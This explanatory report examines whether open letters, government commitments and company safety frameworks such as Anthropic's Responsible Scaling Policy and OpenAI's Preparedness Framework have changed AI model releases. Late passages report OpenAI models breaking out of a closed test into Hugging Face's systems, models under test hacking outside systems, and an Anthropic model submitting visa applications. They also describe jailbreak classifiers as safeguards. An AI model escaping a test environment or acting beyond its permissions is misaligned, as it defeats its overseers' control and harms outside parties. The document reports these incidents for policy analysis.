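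The best evidence for this comes from the European Parliament. In April 2023, twelve members working on the EU's AI Act published a letter responding to the pause letter. They disagreed with its more alarmist parts but shared its core message, and they asked the American president and the head of the European Commission to convene a summit on powerful AI. The pause letter very probably prompted them to write, but their work on the Act had already been under way for two years.

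It is harder to tell whether the extinction statement led to the British summit. After it appeared, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that the government was looking at the issue very carefully, and he announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement. However, Sunak had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and in April his government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. The statement may have helped him justify a plan he already favoured.

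The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI also rose, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, according to the Pew Research Center. Between the two surveys, millions of people tried ChatGPT, OpenAI released GPT-4, and Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers. With so much else happening, we can't tell from the surveys whether the letters contributed to the rise.

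Messages like those in the letters can at least change readers' opinions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This weakens the objection that the letters distract people from present harms. But the experiments measured opinions just after people read the headlines, so they cannot show that the pause letter was still affecting anyone months later.

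Better evidence could come from daily polls, which could show whether public concern jumped in the week of a letter or in the week of a product launch. Dated government drafts and emails could show whether officials were planning a summit before they read the extinction statement, and whether the statement changed the plan. Historians may eventually get some of these records. Until then, the most plausible reading is that the letters gave politicians a reason to act sooner in a debate that ChatGPT had already started. On that reading, the letters affected releases only if the resulting promises and laws did.

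### The mathematicians' declaration of September 2026

A more recent letter concerned harm to a profession, and one of the companies it criticised responded within days. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and an Anthropic researcher had published important progress on related questions the day before. According to *数学在被毁灭？* (2026), a report and interview in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, Buckmaster accused OpenAI of stepping up its effort after hearing of their progress. He also suspected that its model had learned from drafts he had used in its coding tool. OpenAI denied this, but said it could not completely rule out that user data had played an indirect role in training.

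Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration. Terence Tao (2026) presented the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and explained that its signers had felt too pressed for time to consult more widely. His signature carried particular weight because he had long been optimistic about AI. Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months before.

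The signers argued that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. Solving a problem is a means to understanding, and they feared that mass-produced answers would leave mathematicians understanding less. They also complained that companies rushed to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. Stanislav Smirnov, one of the signers, compared AI to a mechanical digger at an archaeological site, which works faster than people with trowels but may destroy what they came to find.

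The declaration's only request is that the issues "must be addressed urgently" by mathematicians, the companies and society at large. It does not call for companies to stop working on famous problems or to delay any result, so a company could claim to have met the request by holding a meeting about the issues.

By 22 September nearly 8,000 people had endorsed the Fields medallists' letter, but not all mathematicians agreed with it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that its objections "will not age well", because ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed that the field was in crisis, but he did not want to tell mathematicians who, like him, care most about solving problems that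 their temperament was wrong.

### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead formed an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer, the only one of the 25 original signers to join. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that OpenAI's response to the declaration first prompted the group's creation, though he concedes that companies can ignore its advice.

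Hairer's account is direct evidence that the declaration had some effect, and there is no comparable evidence from inside a company for the pause letter. OpenAI instead emphasized its model's progress. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, it reported that the same internal model had by then resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, and that this pace had led to internal discussions about how to inform mathematicians. Both accounts could be true. The quarrel with Buckmaster had also embarrassed the company before the declaration appeared.

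AGMAI made specific requests, which makes OpenAI's conduct easier to judge. More than 600 people answered AGMAI's call for views, and it published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* on 29 September 2026. A week later, OpenAI released a large batch of results and described its methods in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
| --- | --- |
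| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined, saying it was important to continue |
| Deposit results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Have a computer check the proofs, as far as possible | Published computer-checkable versions of many proofs and promised more |
| For each result, give the model, prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost | Published ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of the computing used |
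| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on attempted problems |
| Pay for work to help people understand the results, with independent non-profits choosing the projects | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice and promised better citations and clearer writing in future releases. Ten days later it pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation, according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026). The pressure probably changed how OpenAI presented its results, although a week was too short to redo much of the work, and OpenAI might have planned some of these steps anyway. The pressure did not change the practice the signers had objected to most.

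The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics, which several prominent mathematicians had launched in September, accused OpenAI of ignoring the group's central request and called the publication of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" (AHM, 2026). It urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. A boycott could give the critics some of the leverage that Google's staff had in 2018 if enough of the mathematicians OpenAI needs joined. But OpenAI's later results suggest that it could manage without them, at least for a while.

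On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of another of the million-dollar problems. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), published in November, a committee of outside experts accepted the proof but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. The Fields medallists had made the same complaint about earlier results.

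Ten weeks after the declaration, OpenAI was still solving famous problems with its own models and announcing the answers. On 24 November it released solutions to what *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) calls the two big open problems in optimization. One solution is a faster kind of algorithm for linear programming, a standard method for allocating limited resources. The other disproves a conjecture about the shortest paths along the edges of many-dimensional shapes.

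Mathematicians also wanted OpenAI to disclose results faster. AGMAI asked companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, but also to publish any significant result as soon as they responsibly could. On 27 October theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the group's call for the immediate release of a result that OpenAI had held back until a computer had checked it. The quoted passage does not name the result, but the date suggests the Yang–Mills proof, in which case part of that work was not yet public. The mathematicians wanted faster disclosure because once a company has an answer, secrecy gives it and its chosen experts a head start over everyone else. OpenAI could grant this request without giving up anything it valued much.

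On 16 September, 42 other mathematicians, all Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote instead to the academy's president, saying that the speed of AI development should worry people. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) argues that mathematicians can judge this speed for themselves, so the public need not suspect them of repeating the companies' hype. The academy cannot stop a training run, but government ministers may listen to its advice.

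### Rules that researchers control

Researchers who run an institution that others want to enter can act without a company's consent. STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may still use AI.

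These rules address much the same worry as the Fields medallists' declaration, but the committee did not have to persuade anyone. It can reject a paper that arrives without a video, so an author who wants a place at STOC has a strong reason to make one. Even with the limits, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. There might have been more without them, though many authors probably never wanted to submit more than five papers. The video rule may do more to change conduct, because making a video for each paper takes effort and is hard to do without some understanding of the proof.

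The committee has power only over people who need the conference. An academic may need a STOC paper to get a job. OpenAI's linear programming result falls within the conference's subject, but the company could announce it without submitting it to anyone.

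## Promises companies make to governments, and how many they keep

Unlike people who write an open letter, a government that asks individual AI companies to hold back can threaten to pass a law if they refuse. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On 21 July those four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, made eight promises. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

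### The eight commitments of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the companies' voluntary commitments, which is about three pages long. The first commitment is to "red-team" models, which means trying to make them do something harmful to find their weaknesses.

| | What the company promises | What it could change about a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
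| 1 | To red-team its models, with outside experts, for biological, cyber and other risks | Adds tests to each major release, but names no result that would stop it |
| 2 | To share information about risks with other companies and governments | Nothing directly |
| 3 | To protect unreleased model weights from theft | Makes leaks less likely |
| 4 | To reward outsiders who report flaws | Mostly affects repairs after release |
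| 5 | To mark audio and images as AI-generated | Adds a feature to some products |
| 6 | To report publicly on each major model's abilities, limits and safety tests | Adds a document |
| 7 | To prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | Nothing directly |
| 8 | To build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | Nothing directly |

According to the document's introduction, companies must make sure their products are safe before offering them to the public, but none of the eight commitments obliges a company to withhold a model that does badly in its tests. The third commitment protects only weights that a company has not released, so it does not stop a company from publishing them. Meta had published the weights of Llama 2 three days before signing, and it went on publishing the weights of later models.

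The scope was also narrow at first. The July commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. A company slightly behind the leader could therefore have released one model after another without having to test or report on any of them. When the second group joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which closed most of this gap.

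The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering much the same issues took effect. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments.

### Scoring sixteen companies on thirty indicators

Wang and colleagues, at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, did the monitoring instead. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all 16 signers. A company passed an indicator if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers read blog posts, technical reports, policies and system cards, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They did not use leaks or press reports.

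The seventh commitment, for example, includes a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of a company's products. To pass, a company had to publicly identify such a team and show that it had either adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Two of the four researchers scored each company separately, giving a source and a quotation for every decision, and all four discussed any disagreement. Only Google and Inflection passed, while OpenAI, which had the best overall score, failed. Google's and Inflection's documents showed that safety assessments were part of the process before a launch and that the teams could use a full range of tools to block malicious users.

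| Joined | Scores | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The 16 signers averaged 53%. The study's text lists Adobe's score as 36.7%, which would lower the average to about 52%, but the reported averages for all signers and for the September group are both correct only if Adobe scored 50%.

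Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. (One passage gives the average as 22.9%, but 17% matches the individual companies' scores.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each passing two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

The gap between the July and September groups probably has more to do with the companies' size and the kind of models they build than with when they signed. Inflection signed in July but scored the same as the weakest September signers. The other six July signers took the top six places, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models. Inflection is weak evidence, though, because it is only one company and had lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024.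 Apple's score is hard to compare with the rest because Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

### What the scores leave out

A company that kept a promise without publishing anything about it scored zero. Only the sixth commitment is a promise to report to the public, so the scores mostly depend on disclosures that companies had not promised to make. This matters most for security, since a company may have good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. Some of the eleven zeros probably belong to companies that have reasonable security but publish nothing about it. Others belong to companies that had little to protect. Wang and colleagues note that several signers barely develop models themselves, and recommend that future commitments fit each company's business.

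The scoring was generous in other places. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that generate audio or images, so they passed all four indicators on marking such content without doing anything. Four indicators out of 30 is 13%, which was Apple's entire score. Without these four indicators, the average score falls to about 47%. Every signer also passed an indicator on joining a forum for sharing information, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body.

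The researchers also gave a company credit for a helpful step even when the company was doing something else that worked against it. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Because the study relied on what companies chose to publish, a company that quietly broke a promise would not be marked down if it had published a document saying it kept the promise.

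Many of the promises are too vague to score with confidence. The first two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%, and blamed much of their disagreement on the wording. Wang and colleagues themselves question whether commitments as general as "protecting children" mean much.

The scores therefore measure visible compliance, and they cannot show whether the pledge had an effect because there are no scores from before it. There are a few hints of an effect elsewhere. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the Frontier Model Forum five days after they promised to "establish or join" such a body. They must have planned it before they signed, but perhaps as part of the same negotiation. OpenAI and Anthropic later agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models to assess their risks, and were the only two signers to pass the indicator on sharing information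 with government. The agreements changed who sees a model, but they came a year after the pledge and depended on an institute that did not exist when the companies signed it.

On the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signers about them directly, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the answers, companies could point to red-teaming, watermarks and spending on safety research, but had less to show on sharing information and reporting to the public. Neither exercise found a model that a company had withheld or delayed because of the commitments.

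### The Seoul commitments

The promises that sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 went further. Each company would decide what level of severe risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. Each also promised to publish a safety framework explaining all this by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

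The first sixteen signatories included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments. Four more companies signed later. The UK government last updated its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

The promise to publish had a deadline, so it is easier to check than most of the White House commitments. By the end of the Paris summit at least eleven of the twenty signers had published something. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve in March 2025:

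| When the company first published | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Between the summits | Magic, Naver |
| Around the February 2025 deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI |

xAI counts only if a draft does. Its eight-page document applied to unspecified future models, and the company said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that date, 10 May, and published the finished framework on 20 August 2025.

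METR's list still had twelve names in December 2025. The eight signers missing from it were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some of them could argue that they no longer build models powerful enough for the promise to apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, also counts twelve companies, but its count covers those that published or updated a framework during 2025. Later counts will be weaker evidence of the pledge's effect, because a California law has required the largest developers to publish frameworks since January 2026.

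Compliance with the most checkable part of the Seoul commitments was about 60%. The publication dates are also unusually good evidence that the commitments had an effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere and xAI all published their first frameworks within the same few weeks, which would be a strange coincidence if each had decided independently. The deadline very probably determined when they published, and some of them may not have published at all without it. The three companies that already had frameworks might well have kept them without any summit.

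Signing made no visible difference among five Chinese developers. By the end of 2025, none of the three that signed had published a framework, and neither had DeepSeek or Alibaba, two leading developers that did not sign. Most of the companies that did publish faced American or European politicians and journalists who were likely to notice a failure to publish.

Each company wrote its own framework and judges its own models against it. This makes the promise not to deploy an intolerably risky model much harder to check than the promise to publish a framework. A company would break the promise only if it released a model that it had itself judged intolerably risky. By the end of 2025, no signer was known to have abandoned a model because of such a judgment. Perhaps no model had yet come close to a risk threshold that safeguards couldn't deal with, but the record would be the same if companies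 had judged their own models leniently.

### Models that came out before their safety documents

In 2025 the disputes were mostly about safety documentation that companies published late or not at all. By then, companies had twice promised governments that they would be open about their safety tests. The White House commitments called for a report on every significant new public release within their scope, and the Seoul commitments called for public transparency about how companies were assessing and managing risks, but neither set a deadline.

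| Model | Released in 2025 | Safety document | What the company or its adviser said |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's deep research, a tool that writes long reports | 2 February | 25 February | Published as it opened the tool to more subscribers |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | The first version was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No separate system card | It was not a frontier model |
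| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the most serious accusation. Google called it its most intelligent model yet and within a week had offered it free to anyone with an account. Google told reporters that it had not published a model card, its name for a system card, because the release was experimental, and that it would provide the documentation when the model was generally available. The six-page card appeared 22 days after the launch. Outside experts complained that it contained too little about the tests to show whether Google had followed its own framework. Google later published a more detailed version.

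In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. It also told Time that it had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model on 25 March.

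Google can argue that it kept the promise as written. The Seoul text sets no deadline for disclosure and does not oblige companies to show a government each model before launch. Google also published its model card before June, when it declared the model generally available. But the "experimental" label is a weak defence. The White House commitments apply to public releases, and a model that anybody can use for free is public by any ordinary meaning. People need to know about a model's risks when they start using it, and by that standard Google was three weeks late. The promise to report has very little force if a company can postpone its report by calling the launch something else.

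OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 relied on a similar gap. The promise covered only frontier models, and OpenAI itself decided that GPT-4.1 was not one. Grok 4 was the clearest failure of the four. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for launching it with no documentation of its safety testing, and xAI took six weeks to publish any.

The criticism may have had some effect. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card the same day. But EU rules on documenting general-purpose models had taken effect that August, so the rules, as well as the pledge and the protest, could explain the prompt publication. No one showed in any of the four cases that a company had delayed the model itself until the document was ready.

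### The unpublished review framework of 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a process that would let the government examine powerful models before their public release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch. On 4 August the White House presented the process to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and they agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish the process.

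Outsiders know about the framework mainly through people who were briefed on it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, and that the government wants it as close to launch-ready as possible. The framework reportedly covers closed models that show state-of-the-art abilities and pose risks to national security, but one person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests behind that decision may be secret. Some "trusted partners" will get early access to the most powerful models, but the public does not know who they are.

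This promise could affect release dates more directly than any of the earlier ones. If a company has to submit a nearly finished model, the review will tend to delay the launch rather than run alongside development. By Raschka's measure, thirty days is about a third of the lead that the best closed model had over the best open-weight one in early December, so the delay would matter to a company. The company might also lose the use of its own model during the review. Nolan quotes an Axios report that the government would keep submitted models in high-security environments and limit employees' access to them. Most pledges don't cover what a company does with a model before release. That gap matters because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face partly used an unreleased OpenAI model.

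Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, although developers cannot withdraw them after release. Their developers dislike being excluded because they fear that customers will come to prefer closed models with an implied government seal of approval. The review would then be voluntary only in name, since a company that skipped it could lose business. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, already calls it a "de facto licensing regime".

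Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter rules, objects to the secrecy: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Keeping the tests secret can be reasonable, because published questions could help a developer train a model to pass them or show an attacker what officials worry about. It is harder to justify withholding the list of participating companies or the number of days each model spent under review. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether a company kept its promise, let alone whether the review delayed anything.

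### A "morally binding" accord

The administration did publish the next promise, a two-page document with a page of signatures that Trump posted on Truth Social on 29 September 2026. It goes by two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The second name is less dramatic than it sounds because, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain, Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The day he posted the document, he also ordered federal agencies to use the term this way.

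The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, did not. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The September text gave no dates for them, so on 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some dates, which Stan lists.

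| Promise in September | Step and date agreed in December |
| --- | --- |
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems | Announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team by 31 December |
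| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest | Aim to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January |

The phrase about hacking was included because models under test had got into outside systems, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed. The signers also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might one day make sense.

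Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Asked who would deal with misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to treat a broken public promise as deception. The commission may still be involved, since Andrew Ferguson, who became its chairman in 2025, is one of the task force's vice chairs.

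Reactions to the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI depended largely on what people compared it with. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

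The task force began work within weeks. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. By 16 October the task force had adopted a charter and told companies to report such incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force did more follow-up in ten weeks than the White House did on the 2023 commitments in their first year, when nobody in government was responsible for checking them.

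The December dates also make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. But hiring an auditor is much easier than giving one access to the right models and records, and the companies have not said what their auditors will examine. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. Parts of the accord will require little change from some signers. OpenAI has had a board committee with the power to delay a release since September 2024, so it could meet the fourth promise by putting compliance on a meeting agenda.

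None of the four layers includes a rule for withholding a model. If an auditor reported that a company's controls were failing, the board committee would have to make sure they were fixed, but the company could keep selling the model in the meantime without breaking its promise. All six signers had already promised more than that, five of them at Seoul in 2024 or soon after, and Nvidia by the time of the Paris summit.

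## Release thresholds that companies write for themselves

To carry out their promise to hold back dangerous models, companies write safety frameworks that set out a procedure and specify who decides whether to launch. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks. Nine name capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. Anthropic and OpenAI offer the best test of whether such rules work, because each has wanted to sell a model it could not show was below a threshold.

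### From a test result to a release decision

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covers basic precautions, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 safeguards must withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from criminal hackers and most other attackers who lack a state's resources.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect on 14 May, staff first check whether a new model is "notably more capable" than the last one they tested thoroughly. A model qualifies if it performs as well as the older one would have if trained with four times as much computing power, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods have built up. Staff then work out how people might misuse the model, and test a version without the safety training that could hide dangerous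 abilities. They also forecast how much its scores might rise with more training.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the model is far enough below each threshold. If they cannot show that it is, the company must treat the model as though it had crossed that threshold.

Under Anthropic's rule, the company must strengthen safeguards when it is unsure whether a model is dangerous. This matters because the tests are often inconclusive. A company that had to act only after proving a model dangerous could keep releasing models while its staff argued about the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a looser rule, under which the company starts work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold.

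OpenAI sets two main thresholds for each type of risk, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

| Step | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test the model | Staff fully assess any notably more capable model | Staff run automated tests on each covered model, and may add expert testing |
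| Compare it with the threshold | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, makes the assessment |
| Add safeguards | The same two people decide whether the safeguards are good enough | The panel judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Decide on release | The same two people | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates |
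| Overrule the decision | The procedure mentions no veto, but the board must hear of the decision first | The board may reverse it |
| Publish the reasons | Key material, with sensitive details removed | Test results and reasons for major releases, possibly in summary |

Anthropic must also tell its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the company's directors, before it goes ahead.

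OpenAI's panel can only make recommendations. The company's leadership appoints its members, may reject their advice, and may decide without consulting them. The chief executive can also accept whatever risk remains after the safeguards are in place. Leadership has so much discretion that it is easy to see why Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) titled their paper *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. A committee of the board can review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision. No other body in either procedure has an explicit power to overturn a release decision, and the board would need to use that power before launch for it to help much.

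The companies also judge whether they have followed their own procedures. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed several lapses in following the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic prompting techniques that might have raised the model's score. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. Outsiders would probably never have learned of the lapses if Anthropic had not reported them, and Anthropic alone decided how serious they were and whether to relax the rule in response.

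### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. A model would cross the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 although it had not established that the model had reached the threshold requiring them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) traces the decision to the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was below the threshold but had improved at tasks related to biological weapons. After launching that model, the company decided to put the safeguards on its next most advanced one whatever the tests found. It wanted them ready before it needed them and expected to have to refine them.

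Opus 4's test results then made the decision harder to avoid. The model clearly outperformed 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic called the new safeguards a precaution, but its policy required them unless the company could show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold. In the same period, Anthropic concluded that the model did not need ASL-4, the next level up.

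The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous content as it appears. To train them, Anthropic wrote a list of forbidden, borderline and clearly acceptable uses and had a model generate examples of each. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic mainly wanted to stop "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences. It reasoned that an attacker would need help over many conversations, and so would need a jailbreak that kept working.

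Anthropic used slower monitoring systems to detect attempts that the classifiers had missed. It also paid outsiders who found universal jailbreaks, and it planned to fix each jailbreak within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

Anthropic also tightened security around the weights with more than 100 controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. It began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. Because the files are very large, Anthropic expects that thieves will eventually struggle to copy them out before somebody notices.

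### Did the policy cause this work?

In February 2026, Anthropic reviewed two and a half years of the policy and concluded that it "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", giving the classifiers as its example (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic has an interest in reporting that its own rules work, but some of the evidence doesn't depend on its own account.

In October 2024, Anthropic published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that would check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring behind them, and exemptions for vetted users. All of these appeared at the launch seven months later, in May 2025. Anthropic therefore did not build the classifiers for other reasons and attribute them to the policy afterwards, although it could have had several reasons from the start.

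Anthropic released a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day as Opus 4, but under ASL-2 because its scores on weapons-related tests had improved less. Anthropic faced the same laws and reputational risks with both models, so if it had added the classifiers only to please the public or protect itself from lawsuits, it would have had some reason to put them on both. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as a safety framework is likely to provide. It isn't conclusive, because the classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless requests, so a company with no policy might also have used them only on its strongest model.

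Anthropic reports that other companies have introduced classifiers like its own for biological weapons. It counts this as a success for its policy, but the similarity could also mean that any leading developer would have built them by about 2025 anyway, once models became good enough at biology to worry its staff.

The approaching launch may also have led Anthropic to loosen its rules. ASL-3 security originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people it had to stop. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, when it would have to meet the standard, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, such as staff with access to systems that process the weights. The company called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet.

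The policy probably both brought the classifiers into use earlier and determined which model got them. It changed what users could obtain from Opus 4, but no published evidence shows that it delayed the launch.

Anthropic also explains in its review why later decisions may be harder. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

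### OpenAI's Astra, July to September 2026

In July 2026 two OpenAI models got out of a closed test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's best public model, and the other was a more advanced, unreleased model. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that they were looking for material to help them complete the test. Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to launch next, was not involved.

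OpenAI immediately suspended research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use internet-connected tools, then allowed them to resume case by case. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) on the latest models it meant to release. The pause included some of Astra's training.

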